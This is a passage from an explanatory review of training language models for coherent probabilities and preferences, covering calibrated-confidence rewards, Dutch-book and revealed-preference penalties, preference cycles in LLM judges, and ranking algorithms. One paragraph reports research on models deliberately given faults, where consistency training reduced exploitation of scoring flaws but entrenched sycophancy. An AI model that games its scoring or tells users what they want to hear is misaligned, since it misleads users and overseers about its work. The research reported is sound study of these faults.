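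They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For the news questions, the model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its reward is

- 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of q = 0.3 gives the highest expected reward, so the model has an incentive to report its confidence honestly. The reward includes 1 point for a right answer, regardless of q. Without that point, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a low-confidence guess earned hardly anything even if it was right.

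The reward never compares answers to different questions, so any gain in coherence is a side effect. Chandak and colleagues measured coherence on the questions Paleka and colleagues had published about events up to 2028. The table shows the average betting profit before and after training, and the change in the statistical measure.

| Check | Profit before | Profit after | Change in profit | Change in statistical measure |
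|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
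| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The largest percentage improvements were on conjunctions and consequences, the two checks where profit was already lowest. Profit on negation rose by 0.020, from 0.043 to 0.063, which is more than it fell on any other check. A bettor makes 0.043 from forecasts of 0.70 and 0.50 for an event and its opposite, and 0.063 from forecasts of 0.74 and 0.50. Chandak and colleagues' main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but their detailed results, shown here, average only 15% and 4%.

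The paper doesn't explain why negation got worse. One possible reason is that over 96% of the training questions were open-ended, asking for a short answer, such as a person, team or month, and the probability that it was right. Such questions give little practice in judging the probability that something won't happen.

### Axioms as a training signal

Developers could instead reward coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes basing the reward on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour obeys certain axioms exactly when some set of beliefs or goals could explain it. De Finetti's theorem is an example for beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program for finding Dutch books turns it into a penalty that is zero only if the stated probabilities are coherent. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a computer can generate as many training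 problems as developers need.

For choices, Andrews uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a model goes shopping twice with $10:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Second purchase | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each trip, the model could have bought the other trip's basket and had $2 left, so it seems to prefer the first basket on the first trip and the second basket on the second. No stable preference explains both purchases if having more is always better.

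The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern, including longer chains of purchases that lead back to the start. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function gives each purchased basket the highest score among those the buyer could afford. The utility function assigns every basket a score that rises with the amount of each good.

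Training works best with a penalty that changes gradually. Andrews suggests treating a rejected basket as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the model spent. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each rejected basket costs 80% of what the model spent, so the penalty is 0.2.

This measure can miss a violation if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. If the second basket had cost $10 on the first trip, any e below 1 would have removed that comparison and the penalty would have been zero. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact ties then have probability zero. The proof assumes that the model spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on its own prices and budget.

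Simple shopping problems may leave little to correct. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5's average value of e was above 0.997 when it chose between two goods. Problems with more goods and more purchases give a model more chances to be inconsistent.

A model could also have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but ignore the probabilities when making decisions. To detect this, Andrews uses a theorem by Echenique and Saito about investments that pay off in different circumstances. The theorem gives the conditions under which one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all of an investor's choices. Preferring known risks to unknown ones violates these conditions, though Andrews notes that this preference may be reasonable.

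A model can satisfy the axioms and still have bad beliefs or goals. A model that spends every budget entirely on lottery tickets satisfies Afriat's condition, because its choices are consistent with maximizing the number of tickets. A model that consistently chose whatever harmed its user most would also satisfy it. Andrews therefore wants developers to use these penalties only alongside other training signals.

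### Training against a bettor

Andrews reports no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models to give probabilities that leave a bettor no guaranteed profit. Training penalized inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, and inconsistent answers to the same question asked as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one.

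Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can produce the second kind of contradiction. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal writing and 0.2 in informal writing. A bettor can buy a ticket on the claim at 0.20 in informal writing and sell one at 0.80 in formal writing, gaining 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts it correctly.

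A coherence penalty alone does not reward accuracy, because the penalty is the same whichever of two conflicting probabilities is wrong. Projection would move both equally, but training adjusts the whole network, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to make the answers less accurate.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers to factual questions and a penalty for the bettor's profit. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost vanished, but in two of the four runs the model became much worse at telling true from false. Some failed models gave a probability of 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

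A second experiment, with ten runs, added a Brier score for statements whose truth was known. The table shows the bettor's profit per unit staked on new questions, and accuracy on new facts and on questions that require chaining several comparisons.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
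| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |
| Facts, penalty and Brier score | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

A profit of 0.237 from negations means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 0.47 more or less than 1. Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but slightly less coherent. Training with all three parts made it far more coherent than training on facts alone and about as accurate, since the differences in accuracy are within the variation between runs. The penalty therefore improved coherence but not accuracy. The Brier score probably prevented most of the failures, but the second experiment also kept the best of several saved versions of each model, which may explain part of the improvement.

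The Brier score requires known answers, so this method is no longer label-free. Dragonevskiy compared it with projecting the untrained model's answers, which raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but lowered it from 50% to 47% on format pairs. Projection guarantees lower squared error but not higher accuracy. The trained model did much better, but it had also learned from correct answers. A fairer comparison would project the answers of the model trained on facts alone.

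In another small model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the penalty also reduced contradictions for a phrasing of negation not used in training. The profit there was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the penalty. However, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on examples of consistent judgments tended to generalize poorly to new scenarios. Larger models may also need different settings. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of four runs lost most of its factual accuracy. Four further runs with adjusted settings avoided this.

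### Learning to agree on the wrong answer

Another way to train a model for coherence is to make its probabilities stable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times while seeing its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model had learned nothing new, so this predictable drift was a form of incoherence. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give the settled probabilities from the start.

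Drift fell sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. On a test of common sense, the model got 78% of questions right when asked normally and 77% or 78% after training, depending on how many sample answers the prompt included. The Brier score improved on all three tests when the prompt included five sample answers, but on only one test when it included a single sample answer. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

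Consistency training can make some faults worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on models that researchers deliberately gave various faults. Training these models to be consistent, without giving them the correct answers, reduced some faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But it strengthened others, especially sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The outcome depended on which behaviours stayed the same under the variations used in training. A model that flatters the user in every version of a question is already consistent, so the training reinforces the flattery. The paper recommends removing such faults before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

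Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support training for consistency but warn that it can produce a useless model, such as one so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They suggest combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, or limiting how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Limiting this movement would keep the model from answering 0.5 to every question but would also preserve any consistent mistakes it started with.

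A model can also be overconfident even when the betting profit is low. Dragonevskiy found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no incoherence on most kinds of questions, but it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost every question, even those about fictional people and objects.

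## How often preferences run in cycles, and why

Whether preferences can form a cycle depends on how the judge expresses them. A reward model is a program trained on preference data to score responses, and developers use its scores to train other models. If it gives each response a single number, it can't produce a cycle, because when A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. A pairwise judge sees two responses at a time and picks the better one, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

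*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes three ways of using a language model as a judge. The model can score one text at a time, score two texts in the same prompt, or choose between two texts. Scoring two texts together can produce cycles, just as choosing between them can, because a text's score may depend on the other text in the prompt.

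Even scoring each text separately can lead to cycles if the judge gives each text several possible scores and we prefer whichever text in a pair is more likely to score higher. Suppose a judge considers the scores 2, 4 and 9 equally likely for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C. If we draw one score for each text at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle because all three averages are 5, so the texts tie.

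Developers use pairwise judges despite this risk because pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and to agree better with people's judgments (*Who can we trust?*, 2026). The cycle rates below come from general-purpose language models prompted to compare two items, and may not carry over to reward models trained to make pairwise comparisons. That training could either remove cycles or teach the model the raters' cycles.

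### Cycles in the verdicts of language-model judges

AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed opponent. The ranking is reliable only if the judge's preferences are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked this for two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded. For each instruction, they had the judge compare three chatbots' responses two at a time. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each response being better.

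Their hard measure is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts fit no ranking. They counted an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Three comparisons, each a win, loss or tie, have 27 possible results, of which 13 fit some ranking (ties allowed) and 14 do not. Only two of those 14 are cycles. The other 12 each include at least one tie, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

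The soft measure also accounts for the strength of preferences. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score and makes the chance of winning a logistic function of the difference in scores. Log-odds therefore add, so if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, A should beat C with probability 0.84. The soft measure predicts each probability from the other two in this way and averages the discrepancies, so it is zero for a judge that fits the model.

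Xu and colleagues chose trios of chatbots, some close in quality and others further apart. In the "no ties" columns, the hard measure counts any probability above 0.5 as a win, so nearly all the remaining violations are cycles.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo: hard | No ties | Soft | GPT-3.5-Turbo: hard | No ties | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 1.1% | 0.265 |
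| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.2% | 0.259 |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 1.9% | 0.263 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 2.0% | 0.263 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations were most common when all three chatbots performed similarly. The first row compares GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B, which won 51%, 27% and 15% of their comparisons with AlpacaEval's fixed opponent. In the last row, the three win rates are between 22% and 27%. Each row covers only one trio, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all possible trios from a set of 20 chatbots.

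GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about equally inconsistent in every row, but it produced hardly any cycles. It often chose a response because of where it appeared in the prompt, so averaging the two orders gave a probability near 0.5, which counted as a tie. Without the tie rule, its violation rate was at most 2%. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that once position cancels out, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts follow other fixed habits, such as a preference for longer responses. Always choosing the longer response is transitive, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge can identify the better response.

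Position also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. When comparing the trio of similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same responses in both orders, for all three pairs, on only 217 of the 805 instructions. One of those 217 instructions produced a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and that the model's criteria may be cyclic when responses are similar. For this trio, however, only one instruction shows a violation without position bias.

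Their prompt experiments are better evidence for a second cause. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning before choosing, the number of instructions free of position bias rose from 217 to 301, but violations also rose, from 68 to 153 (from 23 to 47 without the tie rule). A checklist of points to consider reduced violations only slightly, from 68 to 64.

Averaging over all 805 instructions removed every cycle in which each chatbot beat the next more than half the time. One such cycle did appear among the 20 chatbots when Xu and colleagues used a single query per comparison, in random order. The average win rates were still not fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but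 it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this can change the ranking of chatbots with similar win rates. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was the fixed opponent.

### Ties and close pairs

Most violations involve ties, but what counts as a tie varies from study to study. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four responses and 24.3% of sets of five contained at least one violation. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because a set of four contains four trios and a set of five contains ten. A set of four with a violation has one to four bad trios, so the share of bad trios across all sets of four must be between 2.9% and 11.7%.

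Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, credit *TrustJudge* with showing that ties cause 85–90% of violations. The text of *TrustJudge* says only that most violations come from ties and refers to a chart for the breakdown, which is presumably the source of the range. The meaning of "tie" matters more than the exact share, because a tie could mean that the judge changed its verdict when the order changed, and many of these violations may therefore be position bias.

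Wang, Song and colleagues also added up the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most likely verdict. This lowered the violation rate for sets of four from 11.7% to 2.8%, which supports the idea that ties were the main cause. But part of the improvement is automatic, because a judge that never declares a tie cannot produce 12 of the 14 kinds of violation, even if it decides close cases at random.

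Some violations of transitivity are reasonable. Suppose a judge can't see differences in quality smaller than one point, and three essays deserve 5.0, 5.6 and 6.2. The judge will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but will correctly prefer the third to the first. Forcing the judge to treat all three as equal would discard that correct preference.

Brocai and Becker's own experiment suggests that strict cycles are very rare when unstable verdicts are counted as ties. They had six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google compare 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of trios for every model in both collections. The most common violation by far was two ties and one clear preference, the pattern in the essay example. It made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of trios.

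Verdicts changed with the order of the texts mainly when the texts were similar. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on reading ease for 66% of pairs in the quarter that teachers had rated closest together, and for 96% in the quarter rated furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs tend to average out and hardly affect the final ranking. This is because reversing a verdict in the Bradley–Terry model changes its log-likelihood by the difference between the two items' scores, which is almost zero for a close pair.

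A judge can therefore be very inconsistent and still rank texts quite well. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B produced violations in 27.2% of trios and GPT-5.4-nano in 10.7%, but their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the six judges and two collections, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart and at −0.61 with the rate of violations. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but with 12 data points, the second result is not evidence that violations are unrelated to accuracy.

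### Cycles without an irrational voter

Position bias and blurred distinctions are defects in a judge, but cycles can also arise when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank A, B and C as follows:

| Ranking | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

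Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do. For example, two thirds of voters can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it, and it became known as the voting paradox.

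The same thing can happen when developers pool the verdicts of many raters. It can also happen when one person compares essays on accuracy, clarity and style, and prefers whichever essay wins on two of the three. That person's preferences form a cycle if the essays' rankings on the three criteria match the rankings of the three groups of voters.

Chawla and colleagues propose that language models resemble a group of voters. They learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values, and then from many raters' feedback. If a model uses one of several rankings each time it answers, its answers to separate questions can form cycles even though each ranking is consistent. In the example above, three separate answers would form a cycle a third of the time, more often than if the model chose each answer by coin toss.

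### Testing for a single noisy ordering

The usual explanation is simpler. It assumes that the model has one ranking and applies it with random errors, which would also produce occasional cycles. Chawla and colleagues test this explanation with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

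P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A should then beat C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. This condition holds in any model, such as Bradley–Terry, that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent random errors from the same distribution to every score.

A mixture of rankings can break the condition without producing a majority cycle. If 55% of answers follow the ranking A, B, C, 25% follow B, C, A, and 20% follow C, A, B, then A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but A's 55% rate against C is 25 percentage points below the minimum for a single noisy ranking.

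The condition also limits how often cycles can occur. Let a and b be the first two win rates, with b the larger, and let c be the rate at which A beats C. Three independent answers form a cycle with probability

ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c.

This rate falls as c rises, so it is largest when c = b, where it equals b(1 − b) and so cannot exceed 1/4. A cycle rate above 1/4 would rule out a single ranking with this kind of noise, but the rates for strict cycles in the studies above are far lower. Testing the explanation requires the win rates themselves, which take many repeated comparisons to estimate.

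Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs from lists of 50 items on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. The researchers used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, labeled the options with random letters, and repeated each question several times.

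They ordered the items by average win rate and calculated how far, on average, trios fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, even when the items follow a single ranking. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of beating another could only rise with the gap between their average win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly every case, the observed shortfall was larger than expected from the simulations.

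Differences in wording and order did not fully explain the excess cycles. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, the excess remained for every model and task they reported. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

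The excess varied widely. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the average shortfall was 9.2 percentage points larger than the simulations predicted, but for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was only 0.02 points larger. The smallest deviations deserve little weight, because with so many repeated answers even a negligible deviation can be statistically significant, and because the simulated curve only approximates models with a single ranking.

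### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five components, each with its own scores for all the items. For each answer, the language model is assumed to pick component k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with that component's scores θₖ. Within a component, the chance that item i beats item j is

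αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)).

The coin toss represents cases in which a model can't or won't decide. If α is 0.2 and the first item scores 2 higher than the second, it wins with probability 0.80, compared with 0.88 without the coin toss.

The fit gives each component k a weight πₖ, and the researchers compute the effective number of components from these weights as exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). Two equal weights give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. The table shows the results, with an asterisk where the fit did not converge properly.

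| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
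| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The values near 5 are uncertain because the model allowed at most five components and its estimates were less reliable for simulated data with five.

People's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, at 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people, and the third, at 15%, has no clear theme. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the largest human one (a correlation of 0.68). The human data pool many people's votes, so the three components may reflect disagreement between people rather than any one person switching between rankings. Chawla and colleagues don't report how often people's choices form cycles.

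Each question in the factual tasks has a correct answer, so several components can't all be legitimate points of view. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning that the model makes persistent errors about particular items rather than random errors about all of them.

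They checked the mixture by fitting it to four fifths of the pairs and predicting the answers for the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did. The improvement was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Most models' mixtures still had more than one component for jokes and city populations, so some components may add little.

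A more serious difficulty is that the fitted mixture often had only one component where the earlier test had rejected a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B had one component for half-lives, but its average shortfall there was 7.7 percentage points more than the simulations predicted, one of the largest excesses in the study. A single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with the coin toss, so it can't explain that result. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons. For example, a model's answers might depend on different features for different pairs of isotopes. Their results are strong evidence against one ranking with simple noise, but weaker evidence that a model has several complete rankings.

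### One utility function per model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They had 23 language models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted one utility function to each model's choices. In their model, each outcome's utility varies at random around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring x to y is

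Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became more capable. The probability of a cycle in a random trio fell too, to less than 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Differences between the lists partly explain why the two results seem to conflict. Cycles mostly occur among alternatives that are close in value, and outcomes chosen at random from a very varied list are often far apart. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 items of the same kind and tested only fairly small models.

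The measures of fit also differ. Mazeika and colleagues scored their utility functions by how often the functions predicted the option that a model chose more than half the time. In the example with win rates of 75%, 80% and 55%, the single ranking A, B, C predicts all three of these choices and would score 100%, even though the strengths of the preferences don't fit one ranking with simple noise.

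Strong stochastic transitivity is not a fair test of the kind of utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model gives each outcome its own standard deviation, σ. Suppose X and Y have means of 1 and 0 and a σ of 0.5, while Z has a mean of −0.5 and a σ of 3. X beats Y 92% of the time and Y beats Z 57% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires X to beat Z at least 92% of the time. Under the model, X beats Z only 69% of the time, a shortfall of 23 percentage points, because Z has a much larger σ. Chawla and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't rule out this kind of model. It is a more direct problem for *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which follows the same approach with 500 concepts but gives every item the same σ.

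### Telling noise, bias and plural orderings apart

Repeating a question shows how much of the inconsistency is random. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model whether a document was relevant to a query, showing the document in a batch with others. They first repeated the identical prompt, then shuffled the documents, and finally replaced the other documents as well. This design could be adapted to preferences. In batches of ten, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts occurred even when the prompt was identical, shuffling added 36%, and changing the other documents added 9%. In batches of two, the shares were about 76%, 16% and 8%. The researchers caution that these sources are not fully independent, so the shares are approximate.

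Neither repeating a comparison nor testing for cycles can reveal a bias that affects every answer in the same way. Detecting a preference for long responses, for example, requires lengthening a response without improving it and checking whether the verdict changes, or comparing the verdicts with those of reliable human judges.

Plural orderings are harder to identify, because a judge who switches between rankings can give the same separate answers as one with cyclic preferences. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but makes a mistake a third of the time. Each of the three preferences then appears in two thirds of its answers, as it would if the model switched between the three rankings in the voting example. Asking more separate pairwise questions about A, B and C could not distinguish the two explanations.

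A strong enough cycle can't come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. If each preference appeared in 80% of answers, the total would be 2.4, above that limit. The judge would have to be applying different standards to different pairs.

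When the total is 2 or less, it would help to ask the model many times to rank all three items at once. If it switches between the three rankings in the example, each should appear about a third of the time, and the other three possible rankings should not appear. If it instead has a single ranking and makes random errors, one answer should be the most common, with various departures from it. But a model may judge items differently when it sees them all together, as models do with probabilities. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for separate evidence of the rankings in models' written reasoning or internal activity, but they have not yet done so.

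## Turning cyclic comparisons into one ranking

A developer choosing a chatbot, or a nurse deciding whom to see first, needs a single ranking even when the comparisons form a cycle. Ranking algorithms search for the order or scores that best fit the comparisons, and they differ in how they measure fit.

Suppose raters compare essays A, B and C in pairs, ten times per pair. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 8 times, and C beats A 6 times, so the majorities form a cycle.

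### Bradley–Terry fitting

The input for Bradley–Terry fitting is a table of how often each item beat each other item. As before, item i has a score θᵢ and beats item j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)). Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the scores that make the observed table most probable. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these scores minimize

Σ Wᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)),

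where the sum runs over every ordered pair. Adding the same number to all scores changes nothing, so the user fixes their average at zero. The function is convex, so a standard optimization program can find its minimum from any starting point.

The fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as the item actually had. Essay A has 12 wins, B has 10 and C has 8, and their fitted scores are 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, but the fit is poor. The model predicts that A beats C 63% of the time, but A won only 40% of those comparisons.

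If C had beaten A 8 times instead of 6, the cycle would be symmetric and each essay would have won 10 of its 20 comparisons. Bradley–Terry would then give all three essays the same score, because equal scores predict 10 wins each. It would do the same if every pair had split 5 to 5, so the scores alone can't distinguish a strong cycle from three equally good essays.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items in the same order as a count of their wins, because a higher score means more predicted wins and each item's predicted wins match its actual wins. The model is more useful when some comparisons are missing. An essay that has faced only weak opponents may win most of its comparisons, and Bradley–Terry, unlike a win count, takes the strength of those opponents into account.

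The fit fails if an item has won every comparison, because its best-fitting score is then infinite. It also fails if the items fall into two groups that no one has compared with each other. A small penalty on large scores keeps the scores finite, but it doesn't determine which of the two groups is better. Users often count a tie as half a win for each item, and a variant called the Davidson model gives ties their own probability.

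### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, rank items by the long-run behaviour of a random walk. An imaginary walker moves from item to item and tends to move towards winners:

1. Let d be the largest number of opponents that any item has.
2. From item i, the walker moves to item j with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that j won, divided by d. Otherwise the walker stays put.
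3. The score of each item is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

Each essay has two opponents, so d is 2. B won 20% of its comparisons with A, so the chance of moving from A to B is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the long run, the walker spends 43% of the time at A, 30% at B and 27% at C. An item scores well if it beats many others or beats items that score well. In a symmetric three-way cycle, the walker spends a third of the time at each item.

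If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, these scores approach values proportional to exp(θ) as the comparisons accumulate. Negahban and colleagues proved that, for randomly chosen pairs, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per item. Ranking n items takes slightly more than n log n comparisons in total. With far fewer, no method could rank all the items, because some would probably have no chain of comparisons linking them to the rest. In simulations, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. When each item was compared with only some of the others, win counts still had an error that repeating the comparisons did not remove.

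The long-run shares are guaranteed to be unique if a chain of comparisons links all the items and, in every compared pair, each item has beaten the other at least once. An item that never loses can receive the entire score, because the walker never leaves it. Scores are also unreliable for items with few comparisons. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, the top two places went to P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett, who had each done well in a single race. One remedy is to add an imaginary win for each side to every pair, so that a 1–0 record counts as a win rate of two thirds instead of 100%.

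### Minimum feedback arc set

Another approach is to reverse specific verdicts. An arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each pair and has a weight, such as the margin of victory. The minimum feedback arc set is the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every cycle. Reversing these arrows produces a ranking without scores.

For the essays, A beat B by 6 comparisons, B beat C by 6, and C beat A by 2. Reversing the last verdict overrides the smallest margin and gives the ranking A, B, C. That verdict had the least evidence behind it, but it wasn't necessarily mistaken. In a symmetric cycle, all three margins are equal, so reversing any one of the verdicts gives an equally well-supported ranking. A program that returns only one of these rankings doesn't show that the other two tied with it.

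The problem is NP-hard in general, as is projecting long lists of probabilities. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and 20 items have over two quintillion. Integer programming, a method for optimizing over whole-number choices, can find the exact answer for small sets. For larger sets, users often approximate it, for example by sorting items by number of wins.

### HodgeRank

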